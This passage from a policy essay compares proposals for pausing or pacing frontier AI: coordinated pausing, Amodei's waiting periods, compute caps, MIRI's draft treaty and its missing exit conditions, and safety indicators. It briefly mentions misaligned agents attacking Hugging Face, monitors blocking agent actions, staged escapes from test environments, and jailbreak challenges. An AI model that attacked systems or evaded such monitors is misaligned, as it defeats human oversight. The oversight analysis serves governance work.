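Alaga and Schuett don't define what score counts as a failure or how alike two models must be to count as similar. Both questions would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Someone would have had to decide whether that uncertain result was a failure and whether it meant stopping work on Anthropic's Mythos, which Scientific American reported the company had declined to release that spring because it was too good at finding software flaws.

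A shared trigger also produces more false alarms, because an alarm at any one developer stops all of them. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance that a false alarm stops all five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, but that makes missing a real danger more likely. They leave open how to balance the two risks.

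Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold for restarting could be stricter than the danger threshold for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. For example, a model that triggered a pause by breaking into three of ten test networks might have to fail to break into twenty new ones, with its safeguards on, before work resumed. They expect that whoever decides will need discretion, because each case will differ. The choice of who decides also matters because a developer whose own model never failed will want to restart before the one whose model did. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

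| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
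| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) ranks voluntary pausing last among its proposals. A contract between developers is stronger, but a company could break it and pay the penalty. The paper considers a mutual auditor, hired by all the developers, close to the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept, and says the law should eventually require pauses.

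A mutual auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and could notify rivals so that they wouldn't have to talk to each other. But a company might lose billions of dollars because of one auditor's judgment. If developers used several auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett named ARC Evals, now called METR, as the only organisation that seemed able to do the job in 2023. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from the inside, but it cannot stop work at Anthropic or any other developer.

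Alaga and Schuett also warn that a pause could end with a sudden jump in ability. If developers are allowed to keep improving their methods on small models, they can apply all the improvements to a large one on the day the pause ends. A pause therefore has to cover some research as well as large training runs.

### From pausing to pacing

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry preferred the word "pacing". On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary. The request did not specify what would trigger a slowdown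 or what would end it.

The letter had 1,324 signatories within days, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google, according to a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) followed with a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face that July had shown what misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could take over computers across the internet.

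The plan has three steps. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, and that it "does not mean halting model training".

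Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He considers current models worth studying, and thinks an extra year or two of this work before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That estimate is a useful benchmark for the proposals that followed.

### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the outline, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises all of it:

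- Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- Developers wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
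- Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The capability thresholds resemble the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. If they became law, they would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove its main reason for withdrawing the promise. It would again be hard to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, though a government would make the decision.

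Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which Amodei called experiments. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in thick fog near a cliff.

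Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It has moved staff to security and monitoring, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Unlike the 14-day wait, this delay has a resumption criterion of sorts, but Anthropic alone judges whether it is met. No incident or stated threshold triggered the delay, and Appendix A of Anthropic's policy would not necessarily have required it.

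### What a waiting period can show

Under a two-week waiting rule, if Anthropic finished training a model on 1 March, it could use the model to help build the next one from 15 March, even if nobody had tested it. An outsider with the right records could easily check whether Anthropic had waited, but the wait itself would neither make the model safer nor provide evidence about its safety. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter had the same weakness.

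Even checking the dates could be difficult. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project proposal for a longer wait pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers keep refining models after pre-training, so they could dispute when the wait begins. They could also dispute whether an experiment counts as safety work, since some safety techniques make models more capable.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) identifies another loophole. A company could keep a new model out of research on the computers auditors monitor but use it for research on others. Verifying that the company has waited therefore requires audited records of how it uses its computing power, even though the rule specifies only a model and a date.

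A law could make the wait more useful by also requiring the model to pass tests. An outside evaluator would choose the tests and pass marks before the wait began, and the model could not help build its successor until the wait was over and it had passed. Amodei's outline already includes mandatory testing, evaluators inside the company and an agency that can lengthen the wait. But if the law did not require a pass before the wait could end, a model could fail a test on day 80 and start work on its successor on day 91 unless the agency intervened in time.

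A wait slows progress even without tests. Lifland estimates that a rule requiring a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

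These numbers come from a speculative model and are very uncertain. They also assume that developers would apply the legal wait to every small improvement, so they may overstate the wait's effect. Even so, they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

### The AI Futures Project's alternatives

Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means." The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to quantify pacing. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, sets out four options for the US government.

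One proposal is a temporary pause in which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. They could still earn money from existing models but could not train new ones. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules under which training can resume.

Another option would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then give the improvements to its competitors.

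The group's waiting period is much longer than Amodei's. For AI research, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage that research. The public would also probably get to use new models before companies used them to build their successors.

The last option is a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk. The group calls this limit "enormously high". If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40 percent. The group chose the 1 percent figure because it thought the United States might not be able to get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China.

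In August, the group thought a well-run risk limit would be the best system. By November, its writers had become more doubtful about relying on such judgments. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under pressure to let development continue, auditors would probably accept weak arguments, and companies would carry on with the auditors' approval. Westover also objects to waiting until a model looks dangerous before slowing down, because slowing down may take longer than expected.

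*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that no more than 15 percent of a company's computing work go to making models more capable, compared with 64 percent in its example of a company today. Each company would log and classify its computing work and publish the totals, and an auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in AI abilities driven by AI research, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

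| Proposal | What fires it | Who could verify it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing with a mutual auditor | A developer's model fails the auditor's tests | The auditor | The auditor finds that the safety threshold has been reached |
| Amodei's legal wait | A developer trains a significantly stronger model | Evaluators inside the company | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait |
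| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Evaluators, while Anthropic grants them access | 14 days pass |
| The nine-month rule | A developer finishes training any new model | Auditors who can see what each model works on | The model is nine months old |
| The 15 percent cap | The cap takes effect on a set date | Auditors of computing records | A more durable policy replaces it |

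A cap on AI R&D compute applies all the time, so it avoids disputes about whether a model is dangerous. But it provides no evidence of safety, and a company could obey it while slowly building a dangerous model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo favour combining a cap with limits on which models may do research. The cap would slow research immediately, and the limits would matter more later.

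### Antitrust law

Competition law discourages rival developers from agreeing to slow down or pause. Alaga and Schuett point to Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition, and to the US Sherman Act, which bans unreasonable restraints of trade. If American courts find a pause anticompetitive, they may not accept its public benefit as a defence.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, share warnings through an auditor and avoid punishing those who don't take part. They warn that any communication between developers about plans to pause might break EU law. Keeping commitments separate could be difficult in practice. Parekh reports that Amodei's counterparts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the September essay within hours.

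Amodei conceded in the essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would largely avoid the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. Voluntary schemes face the most legal risk, although they are also the quickest to start.

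### Who benefits from a slowdown

Critics also suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to go public, and Scientific American noted that sceptics can see such warnings as a business strategy. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A joint pause could preserve a leader's position, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a leader might dishonestly trigger one to hold back its rivals.

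Amodei's outline includes provisions that an industry writing rules purely to suit itself would probably have left out. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small competitors. States could pass stricter laws, and compliance would not protect a company from being sued for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

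Karpf's more practical criticism, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is about enforcement. Amodei had compared METR's evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. That was a fair objection to the September commitment, since Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted. The objection stands until Congress passes a law making access compulsory, as the November outline proposes.

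### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

Slower progress could also mean later cures and less economic growth. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously. IFP, a think tank, proposes slowing automated AI research only if it crosses a threshold of severe risk, and then moving the computing power and staff to applications of existing AI or other uses. The cap on computing power would similarly let companies serve more customers with the models they already have. Neither proposal would recover discoveries that require a stronger model.

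The other common objection is that China would catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this unlikely because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The point about incentives has become less convincing. By November 2026, Amodei estimated that the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

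In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the more important lead is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power provides more researchers and experiments, so the country could slow down now and still move faster later. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they would slow down too.

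These are good arguments for a delay of a few months, provided export controls hold, but much weaker arguments for a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.

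## How an international agreement to limit AI would end

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft's fifteen articles detail what countries must stop and how others can check, but none specifies the conditions for ending the limits.

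### A limit on computing power

The agreement defines *artificial superintelligence* as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability that no inspector could safely test for. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Miotti and Wasil had already drafted a treaty that takes this approach in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

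| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | An international technical body monitors the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception, for instance for medical technology |
| More than 10²³ operations of post-training on an existing model | Banned |

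The upper limit on training is low compared with what frontier developers already use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Frontier developers would therefore meet the trigger on the day the agreement took effect. They could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones of that size.

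The technical body could also pause an approved run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" until it judged the run safe to continue. That wording is as vague as most company clauses, but the technical body would interpret it rather than the developer.

Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a banned run.

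Inspectors at the monitored sites could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

A fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models over time as algorithms improve. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep models at the same level for four years, the technical body would have to lower the upper limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), which sixteen chips could perform in nine days.

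The agreement therefore also restricts research on better algorithms and chips. This restriction is harder to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. The draft relies on interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers.

The United States and China would each have a veto over changes to the limits. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The veto would prevent either country from raising a limit alone, but it would also let either one block a reduction, even if better algorithms had made the existing limit less effective.

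### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to build a dangerous system once it decided to break the rules. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb so that others would have time to react. A September 2026 proposal would apply the same idea to AI by limiting models and chips enough to keep even a skilled, well-funded team two to three years away from dangerous capabilities.

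Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train and a country has hidden 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about that size. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the breakout time is

10²⁷ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years.

If better algorithms then cut the required computation to a third, the breakout time would fall to just over one year. To restore it, the other countries would have to detect smaller clusters or make everyone start from a less advanced point, perhaps by making companies delete their strongest models.

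A capability limit doesn't account for how a model just below a dangerous level can speed up the research that leads to its successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Progress may therefore be fastest just before models become dangerous. Testers also can't confirm that a model has crossed the limit until someone has trained it, and by then a thief could steal it.

Breakout time also has a weakness, because someone has to forecast it. Engineers can calculate how fast a centrifuge enriches uranium, but two governments' estimates of AI breakout time could easily differ by years because they disagree about the pace of research. The proposal allows for this by aiming for a breakout time of three years in the hope of getting at least one. Breakout time is probably most useful for setting a limit on computing power, which inspectors can check before training starts.

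Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of having countries destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the researchers decided that this extra time was not clearly worth losing the use of existing AI.

### What would lift the limits

Scher and colleagues discuss the end of the agreement only in the paper that accompanies the draft. They suggest that the conditions might include:

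- an alignment research field with a "years-long track record" of solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate and that the halt might last decades. They do not propose a way to measure any of these conditions or say who would judge whether they are met.

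Under the articles, the agreement has no end date, and a conference reviews it every three years. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

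### Grading the ways out

Lennart Finke's July 2026 study, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is about this missing part. Finke assumes a limit on computing power that members raise in steps, each time a relaxation condition is true, and judges possible conditions by four standards:

- *Accuracy*: the condition is true only if the risks really have fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
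- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell when the condition is true, from evidence they all trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a country that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- *Precedent*: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them this way, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Sovereignty ranks high because a country that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, and because Finke assumes the other members could not switch off its chips.

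| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium (low in Finke's text) |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
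| Progress in preparedness, including safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition for ending the agreement is both easy to verify and a close measure of whether AI development can safely resume. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date will pass whether or not safety research has succeeded. Progress in safety research is a much closer measure, but people have to judge it. Replacing their judgment with a test makes the condition easier to check, but also gives companies a reason to focus on passing the test rather than on safety.

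Finke describes one such test, in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions. None got answers to all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition for relaxing limits based on the first result would have been easy to verify, but a model whose protections could be broken would have met it.

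The "high" rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke acknowledges that it can be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or its user, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. An absence of incidents under the limits would also be weak evidence about the safety of stronger models.

### How other treaties end

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None includes criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Instead, they mostly set a duration and rules for leaving.

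The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years at a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any member end it after a minimum term by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan eventually did so. Several arms-control treaties allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events", the same phrase that Scher and colleagues use. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise it.

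Countries that ban biological weapons do not hope to resume making them once they are safer, so the treaty does not need terms for lifting the ban. Many governments that limited AI would still want the benefits of stronger systems later, which would give them a reason to agree on such terms even without a precedent.

The closest model in the survey is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer. Its members did not yet know which limits they needed, so they committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke proposes that members of an AI agreement set limits first and work out the conditions for relaxing them later.

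### Five years, then new conditions

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Members would have to accept the conditions, which should prevent the organisation from choosing ones that are far too strict or too lax. If members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

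Any member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

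This plan would at least make somebody responsible for writing the missing conditions. But since an extension requires agreement, a country that wanted to resume development could presumably refuse both the conditions and the extension, and wait for the limits to expire. Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to keep the limits could veto any increase. A deadlock would therefore end Finke's agreement but preserve MIRI's, whether or not AI had become safer. Finke suggests reducing the risk of deadlock by letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase.

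Developers could also spend the five years preparing for the day the limits expire. Finke notes that any fixed end date has this problem, and that members might need additional restrictions to prevent it.

### Whose consensus?

The best-known condition for lifting limits on AI is expert consensus. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* requires both expert consensus and public buy-in before its proposed prohibition could end. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. They include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

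The statement does not define "expert." Researchers at frontier companies know the newest models best, but their employers would profit from ending the prohibition. A rule against financial ties, like the FDA's for its monitoring committees, would exclude most of these researchers. Academics are more independent but often have less access to the models. If governments appointed the experts, each could choose people who already agreed with it.

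The result would also depend on the question asked. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government eager to resume development could have cited the other 62 percent, who thought the chance was lower, and reported that most experts considered catastrophe unlikely. Yet even a 5 percent chance of extinction would be a far greater risk than any other industry is allowed to impose on the public.

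Finke suggests two tasks for a council of experts. It could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the estimate if they cared more about unemployment than the council did, or were more willing to take risks. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A list is easier to check, but it might omit a danger nobody knew about when the council wrote it.

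Someone must also decide how many experts must object to block a decision to lift the limits. Suppose a council has 20 members and development has become safe, but each member has an independent 5 percent chance of objecting anyway. If one objection is enough to block, the council will wrongly keep the limits 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring three objections lowers this to about 8 percent, but the council would then also overrule two members who had noticed a real danger.

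The prohibition could not end without public buy-in, even if experts were unanimous. A poll or referendum could measure that buy-in, but the statement does not specify which countries' citizens must agree or how large a majority is needed.

Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the missing definitions by pointing out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of a petition, but the governments that wrote the treaty would still have to define the terms.

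### Should there be an exit at all?

Some people want limits on AI that never end. On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and seek agreements against it worldwide, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

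The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a federal regulator set safety rules. Like the 2014 pause on virus research, this pause would end once the regulator issued the rules, even if they were weak.

The main argument for a permanent ban is that experts can agree that superintelligence is safe and still be wrong, and humanity might not survive to correct the mistake. A permanent ban would also give companies no expiry date to prepare for. Scher and colleagues point to the international ban on lasers designed to blind people as a precedent for preventing a new weapon.

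A permanent ban would give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, and governments would have to enforce it forever while chips and algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a secret project with the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A pause with conditions for resuming that nobody can meet would have the same drawbacks as a permanent ban, but would not be presented as one. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had both scientific consensus and public support, and concluded that the statement amounted to a ban "more or less forever". That conclusion is too broad, because the statement covers only superintelligence, not AI in general. The policy analyst Dean Ball had a more precise objection. Ball would have stayed silent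 if the statement had said "never", but could not see how research would continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe".

Some of the evidence that stronger models are safe can come only from training stronger models, which a strict limit forbids. Amodei made a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023. MIRI's draft partly addresses this problem by letting the technical body authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. If the body never did so, the "years-long track record" would come entirely from models too weak to be dangerous. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would let researchers test their methods on slightly stronger models before each increase. But each increase would also bring superintelligence closer, and some people think it should never exist.

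## Early warning signs and recorded harm as triggers

Most pause triggers would act later than MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop a large training run before it began, but earlier than NASA's grounding of the Shuttle, which came after seven people had died. The table below lists triggers from the earliest kind of measurement to the latest.

| Measurement | Example | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|
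| Computing power | MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Better algorithms get more ability from the same computation |
| Capability tests | OpenAI must halt development when a model reaches Critical | Testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do |
| AI's role in AI research | Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress | Nobody knows how fast progress would have been without AI |
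| Near misses | OpenAI expects staff to pause work after a serious alarm unless they can clear it within 30 minutes | People disagree about what counts, and may not report it |
| Incidents | OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face | The cause may be unclear |
| Deaths | NASA grounded the Shuttle after Columbia broke up | Very few |

Leading indicators, near the top, leave time to act, but each is only a proxy for the danger, and a developer that wants to continue can dispute it. Lagging indicators, near the bottom, are harder to dispute but may come too late. Some measurements are partly leading and partly lagging. Anthropic's comes before any catastrophe but after the acceleration it is meant to detect, because nobody can calculate a rate of progress until some progress has happened.

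### The chemical industry's four tiers

Before the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site looked safe by the measure that BP rewarded. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, reports that the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average and that BP had paid the whole workforce extra for improving it. But injury rates mostly reflect incidents such as falls and vehicle accidents. Spills and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 and did not affect anyone's bonus.

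The US Chemical Safety Board then asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop standard indicators, according to Keim's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012). This led to API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which sorts indicators into four tiers. The examples below come from *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), by the industry body CCPS, and Hopkins's *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, both of which explain the tiers.

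| Tier | Examples | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An escape of material that kills someone or keeps an employee off work, a fire costing at least $100,000, or a leak of 500 kg of flammable gas | The public |
| 2 | A lesser injury, a fire costing at least $2,500, or a leak of 50 kg of flammable gas | The public |
| 3 | Pressure leaves its safe range, a relief valve opens, or equipment fails an inspection | The company |
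| 4 | Staff complete safety training and repairs on schedule | The company |

No tier requires a plant to shut down. The figures help managers anticipate problems, and the managers decide how to respond.

In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends that companies track each important safeguard with both a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator might be the share of critical equipment that staff inspect on time, and the lagging one how often that equipment fails. If inspections are late but nothing fails, the company is probably measuring the wrong activity. If equipment fails despite timely inspections, the inspections don't work. HSE also wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the level at which a poor reading needs attention. By the same reasoning,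 an AI developer's research leads would not set the level that stops their own training run.

This comparison is less useful for rare disasters, because a weak safeguard can go years without a visible failure. Hopkins therefore thinks the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter less than whether an event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate. A site with one leak last year and two this year may have been unlucky, whereas a rise from 100 to 200 almost certainly means something has got worse. Hopkins advises starting from the harm and working back only as far as the first event that is frequent enough to measure this way.

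For AI, the early warning signs are probably near misses on the developer's own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) partly concerns how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, a monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions in August 2026. A block is roughly like a relief valve opening, since a safeguard had to act and did. Anthropic had analysed more than a billion actions, so there were over 21,000 blocks, enough to show a trend.

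A separate system that reviews agents' past actions produces counts that would make poor triggers. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sent the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. The second number may depend on how many transcripts the reviewers have time to read.

*Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper for chemical engineers, objects to treating near misses as early warnings because something has already gone wrong by then. It also warns that the search for leading indicators can push companies towards "obscure and low value metrics". Whether a near miss counts as an early warning matters little for a pause trigger, but the concern about metrics applies to any developer that chooses its own measurements.

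### Gaming the figures

Hopkins warns that once an indicator affects people's pay, they have a reason to manage the indicator instead of safety. Counts of safety activity are the easiest to distort. A manager can shorten a course to train more people without feeling dishonest, but understating equipment failures requires some dishonesty. An AI developer could likewise run more safety tests by making each one less thorough.

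Failure counts also depend on how incidents are estimated, defined and disclosed. Companies estimate the weight of a gas leak from the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole, which leaves room for an estimate just under 500 kg. In 2021, the industry moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate acids in either tier, because such spills tended to do less damage. CCPS acknowledged that this might reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled. In AI, California alleges that OpenAI had more than 80 incidents, while the company had disclosed 27. A trigger set at 50 would have fired on California's count but not on OpenAI's.

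CCPS says that near-miss reports often increase when a company starts collecting them, because staff become more alert, and it treats the increase as a good sign. A pause trigger tied to the number of staff reports would penalize honest reporting, and staff would presumably stop filing them.

Hopkins prefers events that are difficult to hide. In offshore drilling, one example is a *kick*, an unwanted flow of gas or fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout. The Deepwater Horizon's drillers took about 40 minutes to notice a kick on the night of the 2010 blowout, and they had missed another for 33 minutes a little over a month earlier. Instruments record these response times automatically, so a company could track them as an early warning. An AI developer could stage unannounced escapes from a test environment and time the staff's response.

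### How far below the danger level?

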